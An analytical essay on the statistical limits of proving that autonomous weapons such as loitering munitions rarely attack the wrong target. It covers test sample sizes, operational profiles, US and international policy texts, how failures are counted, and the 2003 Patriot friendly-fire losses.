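# Limits on demonstrating ultra-high reliability of autonomous weapons through failure-free testing

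## What a claim of one failure in a million engagements means

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Before a state fields one, someone has to judge how often it will attack the wrong thing, and much of the evidence will come from tests. If the weapon never fails in testing, the results show only that its failure rate is probably below a limit of roughly three divided by the number of trials (the "rule of three"). Showing that the rate is probably below one wrongful attack in a million engagements would therefore take about three million trials without a failure.

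According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the sensors in an autonomous weapon measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or radar signature. The weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile", for instance the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The matching may or may not use artificial intelligence. Landmines fit this description, as do the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship and some loitering munitions, which are drones with a warhead that circle over an area until they find a target to dive into. People disagree about where the category ends, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, but the statistics are the same wherever one draws the line.

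The person who activates such a weapon does not choose the particular object it will strike and, according to the ICRC, probably will not know which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. With most other weapons, someone looks at a target before firing at it. These weapons instead match sensor readings to a target profile, so much depends on how reliable the matching is. Militaries have so far limited most of these weapons to fairly easy conditions, where the targets are missiles, radars and warships, no civilians are nearby, and an operator can call off the attack. The ICRC expects current trends, including offensive loitering munitions, to erode those limits.

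### Failing to work and attacking the wrong thing

*AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the safety of aircraft systems, defines "failure" to include both loss of function and malfunction. A weapon can fail in both ways too. It may lose a function, so that the engine doesn't start, the seeker misses a tank in plain view, or the warhead doesn't explode, or it may malfunction and attack a bus.

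A failure here means a wrongful engagement, in which the weapon attacks something outside the targets, area or time that its commander intended. The fault may lie in a target profile so broad that civilian lorries fit it, in a sensor that misreads the scene, in the software or fuze that triggers a strike based on the sensor's reading, or in the accuracy of the strike. According to the ICRC, the weapon's performance depends on all of these.

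The very low failure rates apply to wrongful engagements, not to duds. Commanders can often tolerate a fairly high rate of munitions that do nothing because they can launch another, although a defensive gun that misses an incoming missile can lead to the loss of a ship. An attack on a bus cannot be undone, and the people inside had no say in the risk. A munition that searches a populated area may also pass hundreds of vehicles and roofs for every real target, and each is an opportunity to attack wrongly. If it judged 99.9% of them correctly, it would still attack one harmless object in every thousand. A weapon that never fired would meet any such rate, but the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) expressly excludes minimising failure that way.

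### An invented munition and its claim

In an invented example, a manufacturer claims that its loitering munition makes at most one wrongful engagement per million engagement decisions, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer has run 300 live trials and 10 million simulated ones without a wrongful engagement. The buyer plans a campaign in which the munitions will make 100,000 engagement decisions.

Here, an engagement decision means an occasion when the munition's software compares an object with the target profile and the munition then either strikes or holds off. "Decision" is shorthand; the ICRC objects to saying that weapons make decisions, arguing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

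A trial is one occasion, on a test range or in a simulator, on which the weapon could fail and the result is recorded. The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that the system fails on one trial drawn from the conditions of real use. The manufacturer claims that *p* is no higher than 0.000001. Even if that is true, the first failure could come well before the millionth engagement. If *p* were exactly one in a million, the hypothetical campaign of 100,000 engagements would produce 0.1 wrongful engagements on average, with a little under a 10% chance of at least one. If *p* were one in 10,000, the average would be ten. Even at that higher failure rate, there would be about a 97% chance of seeing no failures in 300 live trials.

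The value of *p* in that definition depends on "the conditions of real use." Engineers call these conditions, together with their frequencies, the system's operational profile. For the invented munition, the profile would include how many of the objects it meets are tanks, tractors or ambulances, in what light and weather it meets them, and what the enemy does to confuse it. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) holds that a useful claim of dependability must state the property, the assumptions about the environment and, preferably in numbers, the level. The invented claim gives a property and a level, but nobody can say which *p* it refers to until the manufacturer also specifies the environment.

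The National Research Council illustrates the danger with the Ariane rockets. The Ariane 4's guidance software was dependable in that rocket, but engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Real profiles also contain circumstances for which nobody specified any behaviour, or specified the wrong one, and the Council regards these as a far more common source of system failure than simple coding errors.

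### Why a design fault has a probability

Some failures are obviously random. A capacitor burns out after 400 hours in one munition and after 4,000 in the next, and nobody could have told the two apart beforehand. Design faults look more regular. Suppose the software of the invented munition mistakes a combine harvester for a missile launcher when it is seen from a certain angle in low sun. Every munition in the batch will make that mistake whenever exactly that view occurs, until somebody repairs the software. It seems odd to give such a fault a probability, and one might think that software is simply right or wrong.

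Littlewood (2000) answers this objection in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. He grants that such failures are what engineers call "systematic", meaning that a program which has failed once on some input will always fail on that input until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when the program's surroundings will next produce a triggering input, and that uncertainty is enough to make a probability the right measure. He adds that some software failures are hard to reproduce in practice because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer.

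So *p* for a design fault is how often its trigger occurs in the operational profile. If low-sun views of harvesters make up one in 50,000 of the munition's engagement decisions, this fault alone contributes one in 50,000 to the failure probability, twenty times the total claimed. The same fault contributes nothing over a desert without farms. Littlewood therefore treats a program's reliability as shorthand for its reliability in a particular environment. At the time of writing, he thought it impossible to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

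War makes this problem worse than it is for most software, because an enemy who learned about the harvesters could deliberately raise *p* by parking them where the munitions fly. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

### What 95% confidence is

The phrase "at 95% confidence" in the invented claim is easy to misread. It describes the test procedure. If the munition's true failure probability were above the stated limit, a test programme of this size would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The programme produced none, so either the munition is within the limit or the manufacturer got a lucky result that a munition over the limit would produce at most 5% of the time.

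It is tempting to turn this round and conclude that the claim is 95% likely to be true. That does not follow. Suppose, with made-up numbers again, that a ministry puts 1,000 different designs through a test of this kind. Ten of them are sound and pass. The other 990 are just over the limit, and about 5% of those, some 50 designs, pass by luck. Sixty designs now have a certificate at 95% confidence, and ten of the sixty deserve it. Had 900 of the 1,000 been sound at the start, about 905 would have passed and more than 99% of the certificates would have been correct. The test was the same in both cases, and so was the 95%. (Designs far over the limit would slip through less often, so this is close to the worst that luck can do.)

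The two batches differ in how likely a design was to be sound before anyone tested it. An assessor's prior belief is the probability, or the distribution of probability over possible values of *p*, held before counting the trials. Bayes' rule converts it into the posterior belief, held after counting them. In the ministry's first batch, a prior of 1% that a given design is sound becomes a posterior of about 17%. In the second, a prior of 90% becomes a posterior of more than 99%. The prior probability that a reliability claim is true is called prior confidence, an unfortunate term because the 95% confidence level is not a probability that the claim is true.

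The ministry could get its prior by counting. For a new weapon, nobody has a stock of 1,000 comparable designs with known failure rates, so the assessor has to base the prior on the design, the developers' record and similar systems already in service. People can reasonably disagree about all of these. A confidence level is attractive because it needs no prior, but it does not give the probability that the munition meets the requirement, which is what a commander would most like to know.

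### One in a million beside other targets

Engineers in other fields have set both looser and much stricter targets. The target for the software-based system that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, or occasions when the reactor needs it to act. The original target was one in 10,000. According to Littlewood, the experts agreed that the evidence supported one in 1,000 but not one in 10,000, and a review of the safety case for the whole plant found that the looser target was sufficient.

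A limit of one failure in a million has a precedent in weapons engineering. *MIL-STD-1316E*, an edition of the American safety standard for fuzes, allows the safety system to fail to prevent arming or firing in at most one fuze in a million before someone intentionally starts the arming sequence. This limit, too, concerns weapons that act when they should not, and it does not cover duds.

Civil aviation is stricter still. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European rules for large aeroplanes limit the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to an average of one in a billion per flight hour and call an event that rare "extremely improbable". A companion piece by Sassofia (2024) says this means that nobody expects the event during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the limit from a target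 of fewer than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each kill, and allows each a hundredth of the total.

These figures cannot be ranked directly because their units differ. Demands on a reactor protection system are rare, whereas a munition might compare 100 objects an hour with its target profile. At that rate, one wrongful engagement per million decisions is one per 10,000 flying hours, or 100,000 times the aviation limit for a single catastrophic condition. The hypothetical claim is therefore hard to prove but may be a rather modest safety standard.

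Engineers in these fields also do not rely on tests alone to show they have met such numbers. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as a prediction. It is the number of times engineers expect the failure condition to occur over the operating life of all aeroplanes of a type, divided by the hours they expect those aeroplanes to fly. *MIL-STD-1316E* likewise requires engineers to calculate the fuze's failure rate and verify it by test and analysis "to the extent practical". So although one in a million is an accepted target for fuzes, it does not follow that anyone can establish that rate by running trials without a failure.

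The manufacturer of the invented munition proposes to do roughly that. The question is whether 300 live trials and 10 million simulated ones, all without failure, support the claim of at most one wrongful engagement per million engagement decisions. There are more than 33,000 simulated trials for every live one, so the statistical support for the claim depends almost entirely on the simulator.

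## What official texts require of an autonomous weapon's reliability

The invented manufacturer chose the figure of one in a million itself. An assessor checking whether that is strict enough would look for an official requirement. For an American weapon, the main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It describes in some detail the conditions in which an autonomous weapon has to work, but it gives no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials.

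### Turning the directive into tests

The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires testing, training and doctrine together to provide "sufficient confidence" in the weapon. The weapon must function as anticipated in realistic environments "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It must complete engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. It must also be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures".

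Much of this is testable. Testing against adaptive adversaries takes more than parked tanks on an empty range. It needs a team that plays the enemy, watches what the munition does, and tries something different the next day. The wording on countermeasures, added in 2023, limits them to what an enemy could actually do. Time and area limits are easier to test, since testers can fly the munition up to a boundary and see whether it breaks off. The glossary counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes of failure, so a manufacturer can't strike a wrongful engagement from the record just because a decoy caused it.

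"Minimize" is harder to test. The glossary defines it as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", without giving the levels. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, interprets this in his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, as meaning that nobody expects zero failures. Elsewhere the directive ties the standard of reliability to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A munition over a town should therefore face a stricter limit than a gun on a ship in open sea, but an assessor cannot tell from the text how much stricter.

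| Wording in the directive | What an assessor could test | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "sufficient confidence" | An upper limit on the failure probability, at a stated confidence level | The limit and the confidence level |
| "realistic operational environments" | Trials drawn from a written operational profile | Which conditions, and how often each occurs |
| "adaptive adversaries" | Trials against a team free to change its decoys and jamming | The team's skill, and how many rounds it gets |
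| Time and area limits | Engagements outside the limits, and whether the weapon breaks off | The rate of breaches allowed |
| "acceptable levels" | The expected number of unintended engagements in a campaign | The number |

The directive does provide for numerical thresholds, making the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre welcomed the clause as helpful for deciding how safe an autonomous weapon must be to be approved. However, it appears in a passage about research priorities, so it seems more like future work than a limit that any weapon must meet now.

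The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For the AI elements, the phrase applies only to requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles, and the department's chief AI officer issues separate guidance on requirements and testing. If the invented munition recognises its targets with AI, its engine and fuze would get concrete requirements under the directive, but the software that might confuse a tractor with a tank would depend on the separate guidance. One of the ethical principles helps a little by requiring that AI capabilities have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that testing cover them, which is roughly an operational profile without how often each use occurs.

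### "Ensure" and "sufficient confidence"

In the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the same measures "will ensure" that the weapons work as anticipated. Scharre calls the 2023 wording "a softer requirement". Officials played down the revision as a whole. The department's news report quoted one calling it "a clarification, not a major change". According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and attributed the timing to a rule requiring the department to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

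Scharre seems right about the wording, but no test programme could have met a strict reading of the old requirement, because a weapon that passes three million trials can still fail on the next one. "Sufficient confidence" at least describes something that tests can provide. But officials decide how much confidence is sufficient, and the directive doesn't require them to decide before they see the results. The revision is also inconsistent, because the 2023 section on testing still begins with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

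### Who decides what is sufficient

An autonomous weapon must pass a senior review before formal development and again before fielding. The first review requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Exempt weapons include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects rather than people.

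The invented munition would need the review, even if its manufacturer argued that the operator selects "enemy tanks" and the munition only finds them. The directive states that a particular model of tank is not a specific target group, though a particular formation of tanks would be.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that tests "assess" its reliability under realistic conditions, in keeping with the consequences of an unintended engagement. This clause requires an assessment but sets no minimum result, so a weapon that tested poorly could still satisfy it. The reviewers must also verify that safety measures minimise failures, a requirement that again depends on the phrase "acceptable levels".

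In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. The 2012 text used "and" to join the three officials who request the waiver. The 2023 text uses "or", so in theory, as Scharre notes, any one of them can request it. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the new directive for keeping such waivers and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Read literally, the waiver removes the reviewers who would judge whether the tests were good enough, but not the duty to test, which other parts of the directive impose.

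Limited evidence suggests that general principles do not always shape the requirements of individual programmes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten AI weapons and tools. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the tenets are not binding. Still, an assessor should ask to see a programme's written requirement rather than assume that one exists.

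### The American texts of 2026

The 2023 directive may be superseded. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) to update it within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. No updated directive appears to have been published by early December, though an unpublished one may exist. Until an update is published, the 2023 text is the one to work from.

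The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". It defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. An assessor can apply the reliability definition to a claim tied to an operational profile, but assessing robustness requires trials outside that profile, such as testing the hypothetical munition over snow when its makers planned for summer. The memorandum gives no numbers, though it orders defence and intelligence officials to submit standardised test methods within 120 days, some of which may remain classified. It also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some officials might consider a test programme with millions of trials to be such a barrier.

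The Pentagon also approved a revision of the military's targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and the need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but Bloomberg found that it does not provide them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

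If the practice does move that way, the same software will need a lower failure rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program wrongly picks out one object in 100,000 and an operator catches nine of every ten such mistakes. There would be one wrongful attack per million objects with the operator and ten without. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the warhead. Under that definition, an assessor would have to test the program and the drone together.

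### Reliability and predictability

A weapon's reliability is how often it does what its users require under given conditions. Its predictability is how well those users can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. A weapon can have either quality without the other. The White House memorandum defines reliability but not predictability.

The invented munition's tendency to mistake harvesters for missile launchers in low sun shows the difference. This happens far too often for the manufacturer's claim to be true, but a commander who knows about it can avoid the error by launching at midday or staying away from farmland. If the munition made only one mistake in a million decisions, but nobody knew what caused the mistakes, it would be much more reliable. The commander, however, could not tell whether a particular flight was dangerous.

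A manufacturer's count of failure-free trials is evidence of a weapon's reliability, but it doesn't show whether operators understand the weapon well enough to predict what it will do. To measure predictability, testers could show operators 300 unfamiliar scenes, have them write down whether the munition will strike or hold off, and then run the trials. If every forecast proved correct, the rule of three would put the rate of wrong forecasts below about 1%, provided the scenes represented real use. Demonstrating a much lower rate would require many more scenes, which is the same sample-size problem that limits reliability testing.

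Learning after deployment weakens both kinds of evidence. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* notes that most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data before deployment. Testers can expose such a system to known scenarios and find its weaknesses. A system that keeps learning can change its behaviour as it meets untested conditions, and an enemy can use camouflage and deception to influence what it learns.

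### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Outside the United States, governments have discussed these matters mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. These affirm that the law of war applies in full and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They also call for "risk assessments and mitigation measures" during design, development, testing and deployment, but do not use the words "reliability" or "predictability".

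In 2023 a group of government experts went a little further, agreeing that states must not use such weapons if they are inherently indiscriminate. The group also recommended, but did not require, that states limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of operations when necessary. It then worked on a "rolling text", a repeatedly revised draft of elements for a possible agreement, ahead of the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. The comparison with the munition below uses only what states agreed in 2019 and 2023, not the later drafts, the experts' final report of September 2026 or the outcome of the conference.

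The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It bases its argument on the duties the law places on people who plan attacks. They must distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and take precautions. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot do any of this, however good the weapon's average record is.

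The United States and Russia, among others, have held that existing law is enough. That law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and many states review whether new weapons are legal before adopting them, as the Pentagon's directive requires. On this view, a new ban would either repeat the existing one or prohibit weapons that a careful commander could use lawfully. The ICRC answers that states can interpret the general rules differently, so they need clearer ones.

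Much of the dispute is about how much unpredictability is acceptable, which a test record cannot settle. The ICRC seems to have the better argument about individual attacks, since a commander can infer little about one village from an average over a million decisions. But "sufficiently" in the ICRC's proposal is as imprecise as "sufficient" in the Pentagon's directive, so states that share the aim could still disagree about every actual weapon.

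### The invented munition under these texts

If the manufacturer submits its 300 live trials and 10 million simulated ones to the American reviewers, the directive gives them good grounds to ask whether anyone tried to fool the munition, whether the trials covered the places where it will fly, and whether it broke off the engagement at the edge of its assigned area. If no team played the enemy in the live trials, the reviewers could reject them for that reason alone, however many there were.

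If the trials were realistic, the directive does not settle whether to approve the munition. On their own, 300 live trials without a failure put the failure probability below about 1%, which still allows for 1,000 wrongful engagements in the planned campaign. One set of reviewers might reject the munition on that basis, while another might trust the simulator and approve it. Both could say they had followed the directive, because it sets no numerical values for "sufficient confidence" or "acceptable levels".

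The texts that states have agreed under the Convention demand less proof of performance. A file with a risk assessment, a list of precautions and a named commander would do much to satisfy the 2019 principles, and the 10 million simulated trials would hardly matter. Under the 2023 conclusions, the useful evidence would show that the munition can attack only certain vehicles, in one valley, for forty minutes. The ICRC's proposed ban would require something more like the exam for operators.

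Both the directive and the 2023 conclusions include limits on time and area, which may do more for safety than any of the wording about confidence. A munition that flies for forty minutes encounters fewer objects than one that flies all day, and its commander is more likely to know what those objects are. Testers can also check directly whether a weapon stays within such limits.

### Whether to write in a number

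The main argument for a numerical limit is that officials would have to commit to it before they saw the test results. Without one, a ministry that needs the weapon can accept whatever bound the tests produce. A limit would also let developers plan the number of trials and spot an impossible requirement early. If the limit is one in a million and the budget covers 300 live trials, for example, those trials are far too few to show that the weapon meets it. A numerical limit would be familiar to weapons engineers, who already have one for fuze safety.

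A single numerical limit, however, would suit few weapons. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea and a munition that searches farmland endanger very different numbers of people, so one limit for both would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the munition. A manufacturer could also meet the limit by choosing an easy operational profile for the tests, and the enemy could quickly change the real one. If the limit were in a treaty, other states would have little means of checking compliance, since few governments would hand over their test records. There is also a moral concern that officials may treat a limit of one wrongful attack in a million as an allowance, although the law requires precautions in every attack.

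These objections are strong against a universal figure in a treaty or directive, but much weaker against a rule that each programme must write down its own figure before testing, along with the confidence level and conditions, and that reviewers must explain any later change. Such a rule would allow different figures for the gun and the munition, while still making it awkward to change the limit after a disappointing test. The programme would also have to state what it was counting, because one wrongful engagement per million objects examined, per million attacks and per million flights are very different limits.

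## Choosing what counts as a trial and a failure, and how many there will be

A failure rate is a fraction, and people often don't state the denominator. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that recognises drones by their sound. This could mean that 1.6% of alarms are false, or that 1.6% of harmless sounds trigger an alarm. The first reading implies about one false alarm for every 60 real ones. Under the second, there would be 16 false alarms for every drone if the microphones picked up 1,000 harmless sounds per drone.

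A manufacturer's claim of a "one in a million" failure rate is incomplete without a unit, which could be an object assessed, an engagement decision, a munition, a sortie or an hour of search.

### Converting between units

The definition of an engagement decision used so far fits a munition that meets objects one at a time. But a munition might scan a column of 20 vehicles, compare each with its target profile, and then either dive at one or fly on. It has then assessed 20 objects but made one engagement decision. A failure probability of one in a million per object therefore becomes about two in 100,000 per engagement decision. Over the 100,000 engagement decisions of the invented campaign, the expected number of wrongful attacks is two, compared with 0.1 if the failure probability were one in a million per engagement decision.

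Multiplying by 20 gives the worst case. The munition can dive only once, so if it mistakes 20 identical tractors for tanks, it still makes only one wrongful attack. When the objects in a group are very alike, the true figure per engagement decision is between one and 20 in a million.

The same conversion applies to trials. If the manufacturer counted each object as a trial, and each scene had 20 objects, then its 10 million simulated trials include only 500,000 engagement decisions.

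Suppose also that each munition searches for an hour and makes five engagement decisions, and that each sortie releases ten munitions. The campaign then takes 20,000 munitions and 2,000 sorties.

| "At most one in a million" per | Number in the invented campaign | Wrongful engagements expected at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | 2,000,000 | 2 |
| Engagement decision | 100,000 | 0.1 |
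| Munition, or hour of search | 20,000 | 0.02 |
| Sortie | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The same phrase can therefore describe limits that differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Which unit to use

Counting by object suits the software best, because the mistake happens when the software compares an object with the profile. A rate per object also carries over fairly well from a quiet road to a busy one, since the busy road mostly adds objects. However, it is hard to decide what counts as one object. A camera may capture the same tractor 30 times a second, so counting every image could turn half a minute of footage into 900 trials. According to *Two months of DELTA use at all levels of Armed Forces*, Ukraine's defence minister said in 2025 that the AI in DELTA, the country's battlefield information system, detected 70% of "unique units" of equipment, which suggests a count of vehicles rather than images.

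Munitions are easy to count because each one is signed for, and the American fuze standard sets its limit per fuze. But counting them treats a ten-minute flight and a six-hour flight as equal. Counting hours of search corrects for that and allows a comparison with aviation, though a manufacturer can accumulate safe hours over an empty range. Armed forces already log sorties, but one sortie may release one munition, 20, or none if it is only for reconnaissance.

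The engagement decision seems the best unit for the requirement itself, because it is the point where the munition either attacks an object or does not. This unit works only if the munition also records when it does not attack. The developer should also report how many objects went into each decision, so that readers can convert the result to a per-object rate.

### Rules for scoring a failure

Before the first launch, testers should write rules for deciding which trials count as failures. In a recent Ukrainian trial, the rule as reported did not distinguish between a drone that missed its target harmlessly and one that hit something it shouldn't have. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*, a Ukrainian-language news report, seven companies entered drones that guide themselves to a target. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving,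 lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. A company passed if its drones hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts, and six companies did. The rule was a reasonable way to choose drones that hit what a pilot wants to hit, but a company could have passed even if its third drone had hit an ambulance.

A test for wrongful engagements has to start with attacks on the wrong object. The type of object does not settle whether attacking it was wrong. Dnes.bg's *Над 800 000 удара за шест месеца* (2026) lists civilian vehicles used for transport among the things that Ukraine's drones hit. One van could be a proper target while another of the same model is a family's car. Testers should therefore compare what the munition struck with the commander's orders for that trial. If the orders were to attack tanks, an attack on a supply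 lorry is a failure even if the law would have allowed it. An attack on an inflatable tank is also a failure, though testers may want to list decoys separately because hitting one usually wastes a munition and harms nobody.

An attack on the right tank outside the permitted area is also a failure. Testers need to set the area's boundary, the time limit and the allowed navigation error before the trials, or they will argue afterwards about whether attacking a tank 30 metres outside the area counts as a failure.

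The test rules need a deadline for cancelling an attack, which might be three seconds before impact. If the operator cancels before the deadline and the munition strikes anyway, the trial is a failure, even if the cause was a jammed radio signal rather than the recognition software, because the munition has still attacked something its commander no longer wanted to attack. Russian forces actively jam control channels, as UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* notes, so testers can't dismiss a lost signal as bad luck.

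Suppose the munition dives at a bus but doesn't hit it. If it pulled out by itself, the trial is a near miss. If a range officer destroyed it in the air with a device it won't carry in war, the trial is a failure. Near misses should be counted separately because they are probably more common than wrongful attacks and can reveal a fault after far fewer trials. But they can't be used to calculate the rate of wrongful attacks without knowing how many near misses occur for each wrongful attack, and nobody knows that ratio for a new weapon.

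If a munition strikes the right tank and kills a child hiding behind it, the attack is not a wrongful engagement as defined here. The death matters just as much, and testers and investigators should record such cases, but a better target profile would not have prevented it. If a munition sent to attack tanks strikes a bus, that is a failure even if the bus turns out to be full of soldiers, because the munition would have struck it whoever was inside.

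Testers also need a rule for discarding trials. A munition whose camera never switched on had no chance to attack the wrong target, so the trial is no evidence that it would have avoided doing so. But a manufacturer may be tempted to blame any embarrassing result on faulty range equipment, so someone else should decide which trials to discard, preferably without knowing the results.

### From a rate to a campaign

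Once the unit is fixed, the expected number of failures in a campaign is *Np*, where *N* is the number of engagement decisions and *p* is the failure probability for each. A single decision goes right with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, all *N* go right with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For the invented munition at its claimed rate, the chance of at least one failure in the campaign is about 9.5%. If the claimed rate is per object and each decision involves 20 objects, the chance is about 86%. The number of decisions matters as much as the rate. At one in a million per decision, ten campaigns of the same size would raise the expected number of failures to one and the chance of at least one to 63%.

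Moving the campaign also changes *p*. Suppose *p* is one in 10 million over open country and one in 100,000 over farmland. If 90,000 of the decisions are over open country and 10,000 over farmland, the expected number of failures is about 0.11. If the fighting moves and the decisions are split equally between the two, the expected number is about 0.5, almost five times as high.

### When every munition makes the same mistake

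Munitions of one type share their software, so all ten in a salvo that encounters a harvester in low sun will probably make the same mistake.

Dependence between failures does not change their expected number, which is *Np* either way, but it makes them arrive in clusters. In the extreme case, a campaign consists of 10,000 salvos of ten munitions, each munition makes one decision, and all ten in a salvo fail or succeed together. At a failure probability of one in a million per decision, the expected number of failures is still 0.1. The chance of any failure is about 1%, compared with 9.5% if failures were independent, but any failure would mean ten wrongful attacks at once. With independent failures, the chance of ten or more in the campaign would be practically zero.

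Judged only by the chance of at least one failure, shared software would therefore make the munition look safer. But ten wrongful attacks in one evening are likely to be worse for a village under the salvo than ten single attacks months apart, because nobody has time to notice the first mistake and ground the remaining munitions. The buyer should ask for the largest plausible number of failures in one salvo or one day, as well as the average.

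Shared software also reduces how much evidence a test provides. If the manufacturer flew its 300 live trials as 30 salvos of ten, and the munitions in each salvo always behave alike, it has run only 30 independent trials.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which fire missiles from the ground at incoming missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft. Such mistakes were rare, but there were very many opportunities for them. In the case with the fullest public account, a crew launched the missile, so Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, but the crew relied on a computer that had matched the aircraft to the wrong target profile.

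The aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The system's criteria were very broad because they were meant to cover the many such missiles available around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The battery also sent the coded radio query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, and the missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

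The crew had complied with its rules of engagement. The inquiry found eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This is a good reason to score failures by what the weapon hit, because a scorer who excluded faults in other people's equipment could have blamed the Tornado's radio and recorded no failure for Patriot. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Perhaps nobody would then have noticed the near miss.

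The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. It counted three friendly-fire incidents. In one, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. In the other two, Patriot wrongly attacked friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In 30 days, the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights.

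Patriot's two wrongful attacks give a failure rate of 18% if each of the 11 targets engaged counts as a trial, and about one in 20,000 if each of the 41,000 flights does. The Board put the number of occasions on which a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft "in the millions". If each of the 60 units had observed every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million such occasions, and the failure rate would be slightly less than one in a million. This figure is rough because units were not all in range of every flight and could track the same aircraft repeatedly. With only two failures, the underlying rate could also be several times higher or lower. Counted this way, Patriot still roughly met the standard claimed for the invented munition in a month when it killed three allied aircrew.

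The official findings also describe weaknesses that many batteries shared. The Board found that the coded identification system had performed very poorly, as it already had in many training exercises, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking other aircraft had weakened. Two losses are too few to show statistically that failures came in clusters, and the Board warned that the data often could not establish exact causes. But treating 60 units with the same weaknesses as independent would be hard to defend.

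### How large the exposure could be

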